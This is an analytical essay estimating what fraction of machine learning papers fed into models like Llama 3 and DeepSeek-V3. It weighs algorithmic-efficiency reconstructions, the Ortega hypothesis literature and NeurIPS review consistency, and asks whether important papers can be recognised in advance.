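The largest omission is post-training. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, describes how Meta trained Llama 3 to match people's preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model using pairs of better and worse answers. Meta also tried PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, but found that DPO took less compute for large models and performed better. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used feedback from the model itself, guided by written principles, an approach from a 2022 paper on "constitutional AI". It also trained the model on worked solutions from its reasoning model, R1. In a test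 on an earlier DeepSeek model, such solutions raised the score on the MATH-500 benchmark from 74.6% to 83.2%. Nobody has catalogued the papers behind post-training as Barnett did for pretraining, so the estimate below assumes the same number, 36.

Developers use evaluation papers to judge which version of a model is better, though these papers don't change the model itself. The DeepSeek report mentions more than 20 benchmarks in discussing the finished model's results. Jacob Steinhardt, probably the same person who in 2013 called most machine learning research irrelevant to AGI, co-wrote two of the benchmark papers it cites, on MMLU and MATH. Developers also use papers about collecting, filtering and mixing data, but the catalogue has only a few of these. The estimate allows 80 papers for data and evaluation together.

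At a guess, computer systems papers add another fifty. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own report, cites work on PyTorch, the software most researchers use to write neural networks, and on scheduling training jobs across distant data centres. Many of these fifty are not machine learning papers, so a strict count would either leave them out or add all systems papers to the denominator.

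The hardest papers to add to the count are the earlier ones that each of these papers relied on. Barnett lists DeepSeekMoE but not the 2017 paper that introduced modern mixture-of-experts layers, and grouped-query attention but not the 2019 paper on multi-query attention, which it generalises. Reference lists give a rough idea of how many earlier papers are missing. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, found that the average NeurIPS paper had about 11 references in 1987, 61 in 2022 and 55 in 2024. Most references are not essential, and they propose that every paper should name the three that a reader most needs to understand or evaluate it. Three and 55 are therefore reasonable lower and upper figures for the number of earlier papers that each paper directly relied on.

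| What counts | Assumption | Papers | Share of 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining methods | Barnett's catalogue, as it stands | 36 | 0.0018% |
| And post-training | As many again | 72 | 0.0036% |
| And data and evaluation | 80 papers | 152 | 0.0076% |
| And hardware and software | 50 papers | 202 | 0.010% |
| And essential ancestors | Three for each paper, with no overlap | 808 | 0.040% |
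| Or every cited ancestor | 55 for each paper, half of them repeats | 5,757 | 0.29% |

Only the first count comes from data. The last two lines also treat every ancestor as if it appeared between 2014 and 2024, so they are somewhat too high. The share grows by a factor of 160 from the first line to the last, mostly because of the references.

Going back another generation shows why full reference lists are a bad measure. If each of the 55 references has 55 of its own, the 202 papers lead to about 611,000 more, counting repeats, or 30% of the literature. At that point the estimate mostly measures how freely researchers cite each other. It would also count nearly every well-known paper as a contribution to AGI, including those that researchers cite only to disagree with.

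The table covers only two models, and other leading models use other papers. Llama 3 used 24 innovations, and DeepSeek-V3 added 12 to the count. If each of 20 more model families had added another 12, the pretraining count would be 276 instead of 36, nearly eight times as large. Applying the same factor to the table's last line would bring the share to about 2%, so the widest count would be roughly 1,000 times the narrowest.

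Twelve new papers per family is probably too many, because open models share many components. Türkoğlu found that 39 of the 48 language-model architectures added to the Hugging Face library in 2025 took at least two of their three core blocks from the code of another model. Llama was the most common source, supplying code to 47 architectures across the library. Some of this reuse arises because the library's programmers began, in about 2024, to write new models as edits of old ones. The count also leaves out data and optimisers, which may differ more between models.

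For papers that developers use directly, the most reasonable estimate is about one in 10,000, from the fourth line of the table. It includes every kind of paper that a developer has to read or build on and leaves out earlier work with only a distant influence. But two of its three additions are guesses and the third rests only on symmetry, so the estimate could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three, and by more if other models are counted.

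### A check on one conference

A count for a single conference avoids some of these problems because the denominator is exact. NIPS 2017 (now called NeurIPS) is a natural choice because two of its papers later became famous. One introduced the Transformer. The other, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", trained a system by showing people pairs of short clips of its behaviour and asking which was better. Language-model developers later used the same kind of comparison to make chatbots helpful.

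Of the 679 papers the conference accepted, only the Transformer paper is in Barnett's catalogue, a share of 0.15%. The preferences paper is missing partly because it concerns post-training. But a trace of post-training could also miss it, because neither Meta's report nor DeepSeek's cites it. DeepSeek's report cites the 2022 paper on constitutional AI, which builds on the preferences paper, but a tracer who stopped there would credit only the later paper. Counting both 2017 papers doubles the share to 0.29%. A trace of image-generation models might add a third, on turning images into sequences of discrete codes.

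Paul Christiano is the first author of the preferences paper. If he was the complexity theorist in the 2013 exchange, he later wrote one of the few 2017 papers that support his own claim that fairly narrow progress on learning would matter for AGI.

But choosing 2017 biases the estimate, because people remember that year for its successes. The other years look worse.

| Year | Papers accepted | In Barnett's catalogue |
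|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 679 | 1 (Transformer) |
| 2018 | 1,009 | 0 |
| 2019 | 1,428 | 2 (RMSNorm, GPipe) |
| 2020 | 1,898 | 0 |
| 2021 | 2,334 | 0 |
| 2022 | 2,687 | 3 (FlashAttention, LLM.int8(), Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling laws) |
| 2023 | 3,218 | 0 |
| 2024 | 4,035 | 0 |

Over the eight years, NeurIPS accepted 17,288 papers in its main track, and six of them are in the catalogue. That is 0.035%, or about one in 2,900, less than a quarter of the share for 2017. The six papers came from only three of those years. NeurIPS also published four papers on human preferences: the 2017 paper, the 2020 and 2022 papers that applied the idea to language models, and the 2023 paper on DPO. Including them brings the total to ten and the share to 0.058%.

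The numerator is so small that adding or removing one paper noticeably changes the result. The zeros for 2023 and 2024 may also be temporary, since newer models could use papers from those years that Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 did not. Adoption counts also don't measure how important each paper was. This table counts the Transformer, which changed the whole field, the same as LLM.int8(), which saves some memory by running models with 8-bit numbers.

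### Methods that companies keep to themselves

All of these estimates depend on developers disclosing what they did. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were unusually well documented, and the most capable models are now among the least transparent. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their most resource-intensive models. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 had no public training code and only four had open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. A company can withhold its code and still describe its methods, so these numbers may overstate the secrecy about methods. But companies built 87 of the 95 models and academic groups built only one, so outsiders have few other models to study.

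Even developers who release their models disclose little about their data. In Türkoğlu's sample, only two of 40 reports described the mixture of training data well enough for someone else to rebuild it. The two coders often disagreed on this question (kappa 0.30), so the count is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be off by much more than a few reports. *LLMs4All* attributes Llama 3's advantage over its predecessors mainly to better and more varied data and to larger-scale training. Barnett's catalogue has only four entries on data and tokenisation, but this may understate the role of data. Developers can cite a paper for an activation function but often have none to cite for a month spent removing bad web pages, and competitors can't see what they removed.

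Improvements that a company's own AI systems find would be just as hard to trace if the company doesn't publish them, because there would be no citation to follow.

Because some research is kept secret, it is important to distinguish the share of papers that matter from the share of progress that appears in papers. Let *P* be the number of papers that contribute to a model, *N* the number of published papers, and *U* the number of unpublished contributions. The first share is *P*/*N*. The second is *P*/(*P* + *U*) if every contribution has the same weight. Backward tracing of an open model estimates the first share but provides almost no information about the second.

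Suppose that a new model needs 100 new methods, that 40 of them come from papers, and that researchers publish 300,000 papers in the relevant period. Then 0.013% of papers matter. If companies stop publishing half of those 40 methods while the literature grows by half, papers supply only 20 of the methods, and 0.0044% of papers matter. The model still has all 100 methods, so the share of papers that matter has fallen by two-thirds without any change in the pace of progress.

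Something like this may already be happening. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026), which describes a tool for finding promising papers, shows that computer science submissions to arXiv rose by 36.5% in the first ten months of 2026 compared with the same months of 2025. If the number of useful papers hasn't grown as fast, the share has dropped since Barnett's two models came out. A low share in 2026 would therefore be poor evidence that AGI research has slowed, and the models themselves would be a better measure of the pace of progress.

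## Is a small share of papers enough?

When Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that a tiny fraction of papers being AGI progress was enough, he gave no argument for it. A reader can construct one in four steps:

1. The speed of progress depends on how many relevant papers appear and how much each one adds, whatever share of the literature they make up.
2. Researchers publish so many papers that even a tiny share is a large number.
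3. Relevant papers differ enormously in how much they add, so a few can supply most of the progress.
4. A tiny share of relevant papers can therefore produce fast progress.

Compute-equivalent gains, the factors by which new methods cut the compute needed for the same performance, put this into numbers. Suppose that each relevant paper multiplies the efficiency of training by 1 + *g*, with a different *g* for each paper, and that the gains compound. A year's papers then multiply efficiency by

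*G* = (1 + *g*₁)(1 + *g*₂)(1 + *g*₃)… = e^(*NSm*),

where *N* is the number of papers published, *S* is the share that are relevant and *m* is the average of ln(1 + *g*) among the relevant ones. If researchers publish 100,000 papers a year and the share is 0.1%, there are 100 relevant papers. If each adds 1%, efficiency grows by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 times a year. The share matters only through the product *NS*, so a field with 10,000 papers and a share of 1% would advance just as fast.

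The gains don't have to be equal. If 99 of the 100 papers each improved efficiency by 0.1% and the other improved it by a factor of 2.45, the total improvement would again be a factor of 2.7. Nearly all of the year's progress would then come from one paper in 100,000.

These numbers are invented, but the count of papers behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 suggests they aren't absurd. It found that developers directly use about one paper in 10,000, which would be 26 of the roughly 258,000 AI publications of 2024. For those 26 papers to improve efficiency 2.8 times in a year, which is close to one published estimate of the real rate, each would have to add about 4%. Some, such as papers on benchmarks, save no compute, so the others would have to add more.

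The argument is valid, but the formula assumes that gains compound and that each paper has one fixed gain. Experiments on language models cast doubt on both assumptions.

### A gain of 22,000 times

The estimate of 2.8 times a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. It starts from a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens, then adds a term for the year of publication that makes parameters and tokens count for more in later years, as if better methods had enlarged the model and its training text. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

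From 2014 to 2023, this rate compounds to a gain of around 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. They did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data, and they warn that recent methods might do little for very small models.

Compute budgets grew even faster, by about a million times over the same years. Ho and colleagues divided the credit for better performance using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. They attributed 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and more data, and 5–40% to better methods. A small number of papers on methods could therefore coincide with very fast progress partly because companies were also spending far more on training.

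Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer alone contributed a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Because gains multiply, it is natural to compare them by their logarithms, so that a factor of 100 counts as two factors of 10. By that measure, the Transformer supplied about a fifth of the 22,000-fold gain. The remaining four-fifths would suggest that many papers contributed.

### Which changes produced the gain?

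Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild the 22,000 from its parts and divided it very differently. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a working model with an older one. Their model was a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. For each replacement they tried several learning rates, then measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
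|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each part of a layer | The same normalisation afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD, a simpler optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Position encoding with fixed sine waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMS normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Below 1.05 |

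No single change doubled efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues then put the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule into one model, which they called the Retro Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains implied that the modern Transformer would need 3.55 times less compute than this model, but it needed only 1.33 times less. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Multiplying the gains gave a predicted improvement of 21.7 times, but they measured 7.9. Both predictions are about 2.7 times too high, so nearly all of the error comes from the small changes.

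They explain this with a car. A Model T engine might perform even worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who tested each old part in a modern car would therefore overestimate how much each new part had contributed.

Measured in logarithms, the four small changes kept only 23% of their predicted gain. If the invented 100 papers lost as much to overlap, they would improve efficiency by 1.25 times a year instead of 2.7. But the size of the loss is uncertain. The 23% is based on a combined gain of 1.33 times, estimated from curves fitted to many models. Individual training runs give a combined gain of 2.7 times, which would mean that the four changes kept 78%. Most of the gains in Sengupta's small test also combined. The safest conclusion is that gains compound imperfectly, so multiplying the claims in abstracts will exaggerate progress.

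Even with generous allowances for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of only about 76 in small models. They suspected that the rest appeared only with more compute, so they trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. As compute *C* increased, the loss above an estimated floor of 1.9 fell as *C*^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer and *C*^(−0.067) for the LSTM. By the formula for gains that change with scale, the Transformer's advantage grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in that compute.

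The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's. The small changes therefore help by roughly the same factor at every size, while switching from LSTM to Transformer helps more as models grow.

The benefit of correcting how developers divide compute between model size and training text also grows with scale. Researchers call this correction the change from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, after the lead author of the 2020 rule and a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain without training models. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss was correct, then calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the 2020 rule.

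Finally, they extended all of these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Basis for the estimate | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer with Kaplan scaling | Scaling runs, extrapolated | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | Calculation from a published formula | 3.7 | 16% |
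| Newer components and mixture-of-experts layers | Ablations and earlier studies | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes, each introduced in a single famous paper, make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. Roughly two million AI publications appeared from 2014 to 2024, so two papers are about one in a million. This strongly supports the claim that gains are very unequal.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

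The figure of 352 comes from a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling runs took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, and the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. Over that range, a small error in the exponents becomes a large error in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the curves' coefficients fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning, because few researchers have studied how to scale it.

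The two large changes supplied most of the total in all of these variations, but the total includes only a handful of other changes. It would leave out hundreds of minor improvements to data, tokenisers or training software. Gundlach and colleagues mention many small improvements like these as one possible reason why their total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000.

The gap may be wider than that. They treat 22,000 as the gain from 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues gave it for 2014 to 2023. If efficiency doubles every eight months, it grows about 93,000-fold in eleven years, which is 28 times the reconstructed total. If small, untested improvements supplied everything that is missing, the two large changes would account for 72% of a 22,000-fold gain on a log scale, or 63% of a 93,000-fold gain. That is still most of the gain, but minor papers would have contributed much more than the 88% figure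 implies.

Another correction would shrink the gap. Newer models tend to have both better methods and more compute, so a statistical fit can wrongly attribute gains from compute to better methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for this may cut Ho and colleagues' estimate by about a factor of ten. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues would then explain all of the reduced estimate.

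Measured efficiency growth also depends on the reference method. In a series of modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM trained to the same performance. But the series has a constant advantage of about twofold over an ordinary Transformer, so by that comparison its efficiency doesn't grow.

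This undermines the first step of the argument for a small share. Suppose nobody published a useful paper for a year but companies kept increasing their budgets at the usual rate. An analyst who used the LSTM as a reference would still record 63% progress in methods, because the 2017 paper would become more valuable as people applied it at a larger scale. A paper's gain therefore depends on the scale at which people use it, and can grow after the year it appears. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that rising compute, rather than a steady supply of discoveries, may have driven most of the apparent progress in methods.

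If they are right, a very small share of papers was enough in the past because budgets kept growing. It might not be enough if budgets stopped growing, because old papers would no longer yield larger gains and progress would depend on new ones. The small papers might then matter more than they did between 2012 and 2023.

The reconstruction also ends in 2023 and covers only pretraining. Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this was equivalent to about ten times more pretraining compute, though such models cost much more to run. One change of that size would outweigh all the small changes in the table, which fits the same pattern. But reasoning models drew on several lines of research, so it is harder to credit one paper.

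### The Ortega hypothesis

Sociologists have argued about the same question in other sciences for half a century. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre" (translation printed in The Spectator, 1972). The Ortega hypothesis is that the best research depends on a large number of modest contributions. Under the rival Newton hypothesis, it depends mainly on earlier work of the same quality. That hypothesis is named after Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants.

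The first well-known test was *The Ortega Hypothesis*, by the sociologists Cole and Cole (1972). According to a review of this literature on the science blog Nintil, they took the most cited paper of each of 84 physicists and examined whose work it cited. Nine leading departments employed 21% of physicists but produced 60% of the cited work. Physicists with at least one award made up 26% of the profession and received 70% of the citations. Less important papers also relied heavily on the work of eminent physicists. Of the articles *Physical Review* published in 1963, 47% were cited at most once in the citation index for 1966.

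Cole and Cole concluded that a relatively small number of physicists produced the work that later discoveries depended on, and tentatively suggested that physics could train fewer scientists without slowing down. The Spectator said Cole and Cole had demolished Ortega's idea. That claim was much too strong for a study of 84 papers and their references.

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test on a far larger scale, using about 870,000 papers from 2003 and their nearly ten million references. They ranked both the citing and the cited papers by how often other people had cited them. In all four broad fields, the top 1% of papers cited other top papers more often than ordinary papers did.

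Researchers might cite famous papers out of habit, without building on them. To check this, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for anyone to know how famous they would become, and the pattern barely changed. The pattern was weaker in the physical sciences, which include computer science in their database, than in medicine or biology. They also used only papers in established journals, while much of machine learning appears at conferences. Their result is therefore only moderate evidence about machine learning.

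The best evidence on the other side comes from *Little science, big science revisited* (Cole and Meyer, 1985), which counted the new assistant professors of physics at American universities each year from 1963 to 1975. Hiring rose sharply and then fell sharply. If only a fixed number of scientists could contribute, the larger groups should have contained a smaller proportion of them. But the proportion whose work was cited at least once within three years of their appointment stayed about the same. Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of scientists able to contribute rises with the number who enter the field. This contradicted what Stephen Cole had suggested in 1972, and Nintil credits him for his honesty.

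One citation is a low bar, however. A paper that one colleague cites may still add nothing important to physics. The study shows that extra recruits were about as good as the others at producing cited work, but not whether they produced more of the rare work that matters most.

Other critics attacked the use of citations. According to Nintil, *Testing the Ortega hypothesis* (Macroberts and Macroberts, 1987), a response to the Coles, argues that reference lists leave out much of what influenced a paper. A scientist may cite one recent article and omit the ten minor ones it built on, which then look useless. Nintil doubts that this happens often enough in modern science to reverse the result, and suspects that complete lists would favour famous papers even more. For example, nobody could cite the original paper on a standard laboratory method every time they used it.

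Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, traced references to the Coles' work through the later literature on this dispute and found the same errors repeated from one paper to the next. This suggests that some authors had cited papers without looking at them. Even experts on citations apparently did this, so a citation is weak evidence that one paper depended on another.

The language-model experiments don't have this weakness, because they don't rely on citations. Gundlach and colleagues measured how removing a method affects a model. They reached the same conclusion about concentration as the Coles, and the two kinds of evidence together make it more credible than either would alone. But a few papers could account for most of the gain and still have depended on the others.

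### Could the few manage without the many?

Minor papers may be necessary in ways that citations and ablations can't measure. For example, people learn to do research by doing it, so someone who later improves a leading model may first have spent several years at a university writing papers that nobody used.

Cole and Cole addressed this question for physics. In passages that Nintil quotes, they point out that most scientists who reach the top trained with others at the top. Nine universities had awarded the doctorates of 69% of the members of the National Academy of Sciences and 80% of American Nobel laureates. This is good reason to think a smaller system could still train an elite. It doesn't show that the elite could do without apprentice work, since students at those nine universities also wrote papers of little importance. Cole and Cole also worried that if science shrank, some of the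 most talented applicants might choose other careers.

They also argued that although a great physicist has few substitutes, many people could have written a minor paper that a great physicist cites once. Nintil illustrates this with three leading scientists who each cite ten papers by less distinguished colleagues. If there are 100 such colleagues and 70 of them go uncited, science could lose those 70 and still have the 30 papers it needs. This is an argument for having fewer minor contributors, but not for having none, because somebody has to write the 30 papers.

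In machine learning, the minor contributions include software, datasets and reports that an idea failed. They also include some methods that make large training runs possible, which ablations on a small model may not show. AdamW saved a factor of only 1.67 in Gundlach and colleagues' small model, but when they used SGD instead, they found it nearly impossible to scale a Transformer with batches of more than 128 text sequences. They also note that some components with small measured gains make training more stable. If a training run keeps failing, its developer can't get the factor of 352 that the Transformer saves.

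When methods depend on each other like this, there is no unique way to divide the credit. Suppose that a new network design doubles efficiency with an old optimiser, that a new optimiser does nothing for the old design, and that together they improve efficiency by a factor of ten. If the optimiser came first, the design gets all the credit. If the design came first, it gets 30% and the optimiser gets 70%, measured by the logarithm of the efficiency gain. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives the design 65%. None of these figures measures the effect of removing the optimiser, which would reduce the final efficiency by four-fifths.

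Minor papers could also be necessary as failed attempts. Imagine that two papers in two million produced most of the gain, and that every paper had the same one-in-a-million chance of being one of them. A field that published 200,000 papers a year would produce one such paper every five years on average. If it published half as many, it would produce one every ten years. The failed papers would be necessary because the field couldn't find the important ones without making many attempts.

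Papers are not all equally likely to produce a great discovery, though. One that applies an existing network to tumour scans was never likely to replace the LSTM. Suppose that a tenth of papers account for nine-tenths of the chance of a great discovery. If researchers wrote only those papers, the average wait would rise from five years to about five and a half. But someone would have to identify the right tenth beforehand.

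Choosing people instead of papers doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the few who produce the important papers seem to produce a great many unimportant ones as well. Nintil cites a study by Ioannidis and colleagues of the 15 million scientists who published anything between 1996 and 2011. Only about 1% published every year, and this group contributed to 87% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations, but also to 40% of all papers. A paper from this group was about ten times as likely as any other to pass 1,000 citations, but the great majority still didn't.

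Bornmann and colleagues found that the top papers also cited a fair amount of middling work, and they admit that nobody knows whether the top papers would have been possible without it. They still thought it sensible to concentrate funding on proven scientists, especially in biology and medicine. Their evidence supports giving those scientists more money much more strongly than it supports giving everyone else nothing.

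A tiny share could therefore mean that most papers contribute nothing to AGI, or that they help the few credited papers indirectly, by training people, ruling out bad ideas and maintaining tools. Machine learning probably has many papers of both kinds. The tumour-scan paper mostly belongs to the first kind, and a paper on a new optimiser that didn't work belongs to the second.

### Enough for what speed?

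The argument that a small share of papers is enough shows less than it appears to, because almost any number of improvements is enough for progress if people are willing to wait. Whether AGI is near depends on how fast the improvements accumulate, which the share doesn't measure.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI required methods 1,000 times as efficient as today's. If 100 relevant papers a year each added 1% and their gains compounded fully, reaching that efficiency would take about seven years. If the gains overlapped as much as those of the four small changes to the Transformer did in the fitted curves, it would take about 31 years. The number and share of relevant papers are the same in both cases, and nothing in the literature counts so far would help a forecaster choose between them.

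Forecasting is even harder when the gains are spread very unevenly across papers. If one paper in a million supplies most of the gain, several years may pass without one and then two may appear at once, whereas thousands of similar papers that each add a little produce smooth progress. Gundlach and colleagues interpret their results as long periods of refinement between rare changes of design. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace around several dates and found little sign of one except in 2017, the year of the Transformer, when progress seemed to speed up. But they had too few models to detect smaller changes.

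Yudkowsky's claim therefore works better as a rebuttal than as a forecast. Language models improved enormously while most machine learning papers had no measurable part in it, which is a good counterexample to the argument that AGI must be distant because most papers are irrelevant to it. But someone who expects AGI soon can't use the same history to show that the few relevant papers of the next decade will be as valuable as the Transformer was.

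## Can anyone tell in advance which papers will count?

Counting the papers behind a finished model is easier than identifying a new paper that will matter. Someone in the 2013 LessWrong thread asked for examples of papers that were progress toward AGI, and nobody answered. Thirteen years later, it is fairly clear what a good answer would have been.

### The answer that nobody gave in 2013

The easiest paper to name was AlexNet, a neural network for recognising objects in photographs, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented at NIPS in December 2012. It had won that year's ImageNet competition, where its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Today's language models don't use AlexNet's design, so the paper does poorly by the adoption criterion. But it persuaded much of the field that large networks trained on graphics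 chips could beat hand-designed methods, and without it AGI might well come later.

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method known as word2vec in January 2013, five months before the request. The method trains a simple network to predict which words occur near each other, and so gives each word a list of numbers that reflects how people use it. Language models also turn tokens into lists of numbers, but they learn these lists together with the rest of the network.

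DeepMind's first paper on the deep Q-network, which learned to play seven Atari games from the pixels and the score, came out in December 2013, so nobody in the thread could have named it.

By the adoption criterion, a much less famous paper was a better answer than any of these. In November 2012, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio posted a study of why recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, are hard to train. One remedy they proposed was to shrink the gradient whenever it exceeds a set limit. GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3 were both trained this way.

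Many experts at the time would have doubted that important work would come from neural networks, at least for language. According to Facebook (2018), much language research in 2008 used shallow methods instead of deep networks. Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston published a paper that year on a single deep network for many language tasks, and their ideas took several years to become mainstream.

*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, a second word2vec paper by Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues in 2013, made the method faster and extended it to phrases. According to the reviews that NeurIPS has published, all three reviewers found merit in it, but one called the improvements "somewhat ad-hoc" and another would not call the contributions "significantly original". Two objected that a comparison with older methods was unfair because word2vec had trained on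 far more text. Mikolov and his co-authors replied that the advantage of a fast method was that people could train it on much more data. The reviewers were right that the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the method, but the reply described the approach that later produced large language models.

Mikolov and colleagues presented the first paper as a workshop poster at ICLR in 2013. The second paper won a Test of Time award at NeurIPS in 2023. A forum post, *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*, claims that ICLR's reviewers gave the first paper "strong reject" ratings, but the post isn't a reliable source because it also credits that paper with the second paper's award.

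Hindsight also hides the wrong answers people might have given. In 2012 a Google network trained on 16,000 processor cores became famous for learning to detect cats in unlabelled frames from YouTube. A well-informed person could easily have predicted that the paper describing it would matter too, yet its training method soon fell out of use. To judge anyone's foresight, we would need to see every paper they picked, including the ones that turned out not to matter.

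### Do reviewers recognise important papers?

Conferences ask experts to judge thousands of new papers a year, so their records are the largest source of evidence on foresight. The organisers of NeurIPS have twice tested how consistent these judgements are by sending about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (25.9%) in 2014 and 203 of 882 (23.0%) in 2021 (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). If both committees had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. In 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

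The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 papers for talks (orals and spotlights) and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. They chose none of the same papers for orals. When one committee chose a paper for a talk, there was an 89% chance that the other did not, compared with about 97% if they had chosen at random. This result makes it less likely that reviewers can find the one paper in a thousand that matters.

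Two committees could also agree and both be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, compared the 2014 review scores with citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between a paper's score and the logarithm of its citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.

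*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) offers another explanation, which is that accepted papers have similar scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of the variables hardly varies. Suppose scores and log citations have a correlation of 0.3 across all submissions, both follow bell curves, and the conference accepts exactly the top quarter by score. The correlation would then be about 0.22 among rejected papers, as Cortes and Lawrence found, and 0.15 among accepted ones. They found 0.05 among accepted papers, which is about two standard errors lower, so the narrow range of scores probably explains much of the difference but perhaps not all of it.

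Later studies of accepted papers mostly find weak correlations too. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports 0.15 for 4,920 ICLR papers and 0.09 to 0.10 for NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023. *ReviewGuard* (2026) reports 0.18. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports much higher correlations, 0.57 across ICLR submissions and 0.43 among accepted ones, and it isn't clear why.

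If both quantities follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.15 means that the paper reviewers scored higher gets more citations in about 55% of pairs. With the more optimistic correlation of 0.43, it does so in about 64%.

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, looked for papers that changed the direction of research. A program follows random paths through the citations between ICLR papers and gives each paper two vectors, one for the work it builds on and one for the work that builds on it. A paper counts as disruptive if these vectors point in different directions. Among 8,586 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with disruptiveness (−0.003).

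That result is weaker evidence against reviewers than it appears. The measure excludes citations from outside ICLR, and it put a well-known paper on diffusion models at the 26th percentile, though the paper won an ICLR best-paper award. It also gives low scores to papers that improve an existing line of work, and many of the methods that developers of leading models adopt come from such papers.

Authors may be better judges than reviewers. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that authors' rankings of their own submissions predicted citations better than review scores did, even among papers with similar scores. But when Beygelzimer and colleagues asked authors how likely their papers were to be accepted, the median answer was about 70%, while the actual rate was about 26%. Predicting citations and predicting acceptance are different tasks, but the results suggest that authors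 can rank their papers usefully while being far too optimistic about all of them.

### Awards at publication and ten years later

A best-paper award reflects a committee's opinion of a new paper, while a test-of-time award comes about ten years later. The best-paper awards at NIPS 2017 went to papers on poker, controlling the variance of a model's errors, and a statistical test. The Transformer paper, presented at the same conference, did not win one. AlexNet received its test-of-time award in 2022.

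Committees have sometimes done better. In 2022, NeurIPS named Hoffmann and colleagues' paper on scaling one of 13 outstanding papers in its main track. Barnett's catalogue of methods behind two leading models includes that paper and two others from the 2,687 accepted that year, FlashAttention and LLM.int8(), neither of which won. A prizewinner was therefore about 70 times as likely as a typical accepted paper to be in the catalogue ((1 ÷ 13) ÷ (3 ÷ 2,687) ≈ 69), though this estimate rests on a single winning paper. It may also have been easier to recognise an important paper on language models in 2022, when people already expected to build larger ones, than in 2017.

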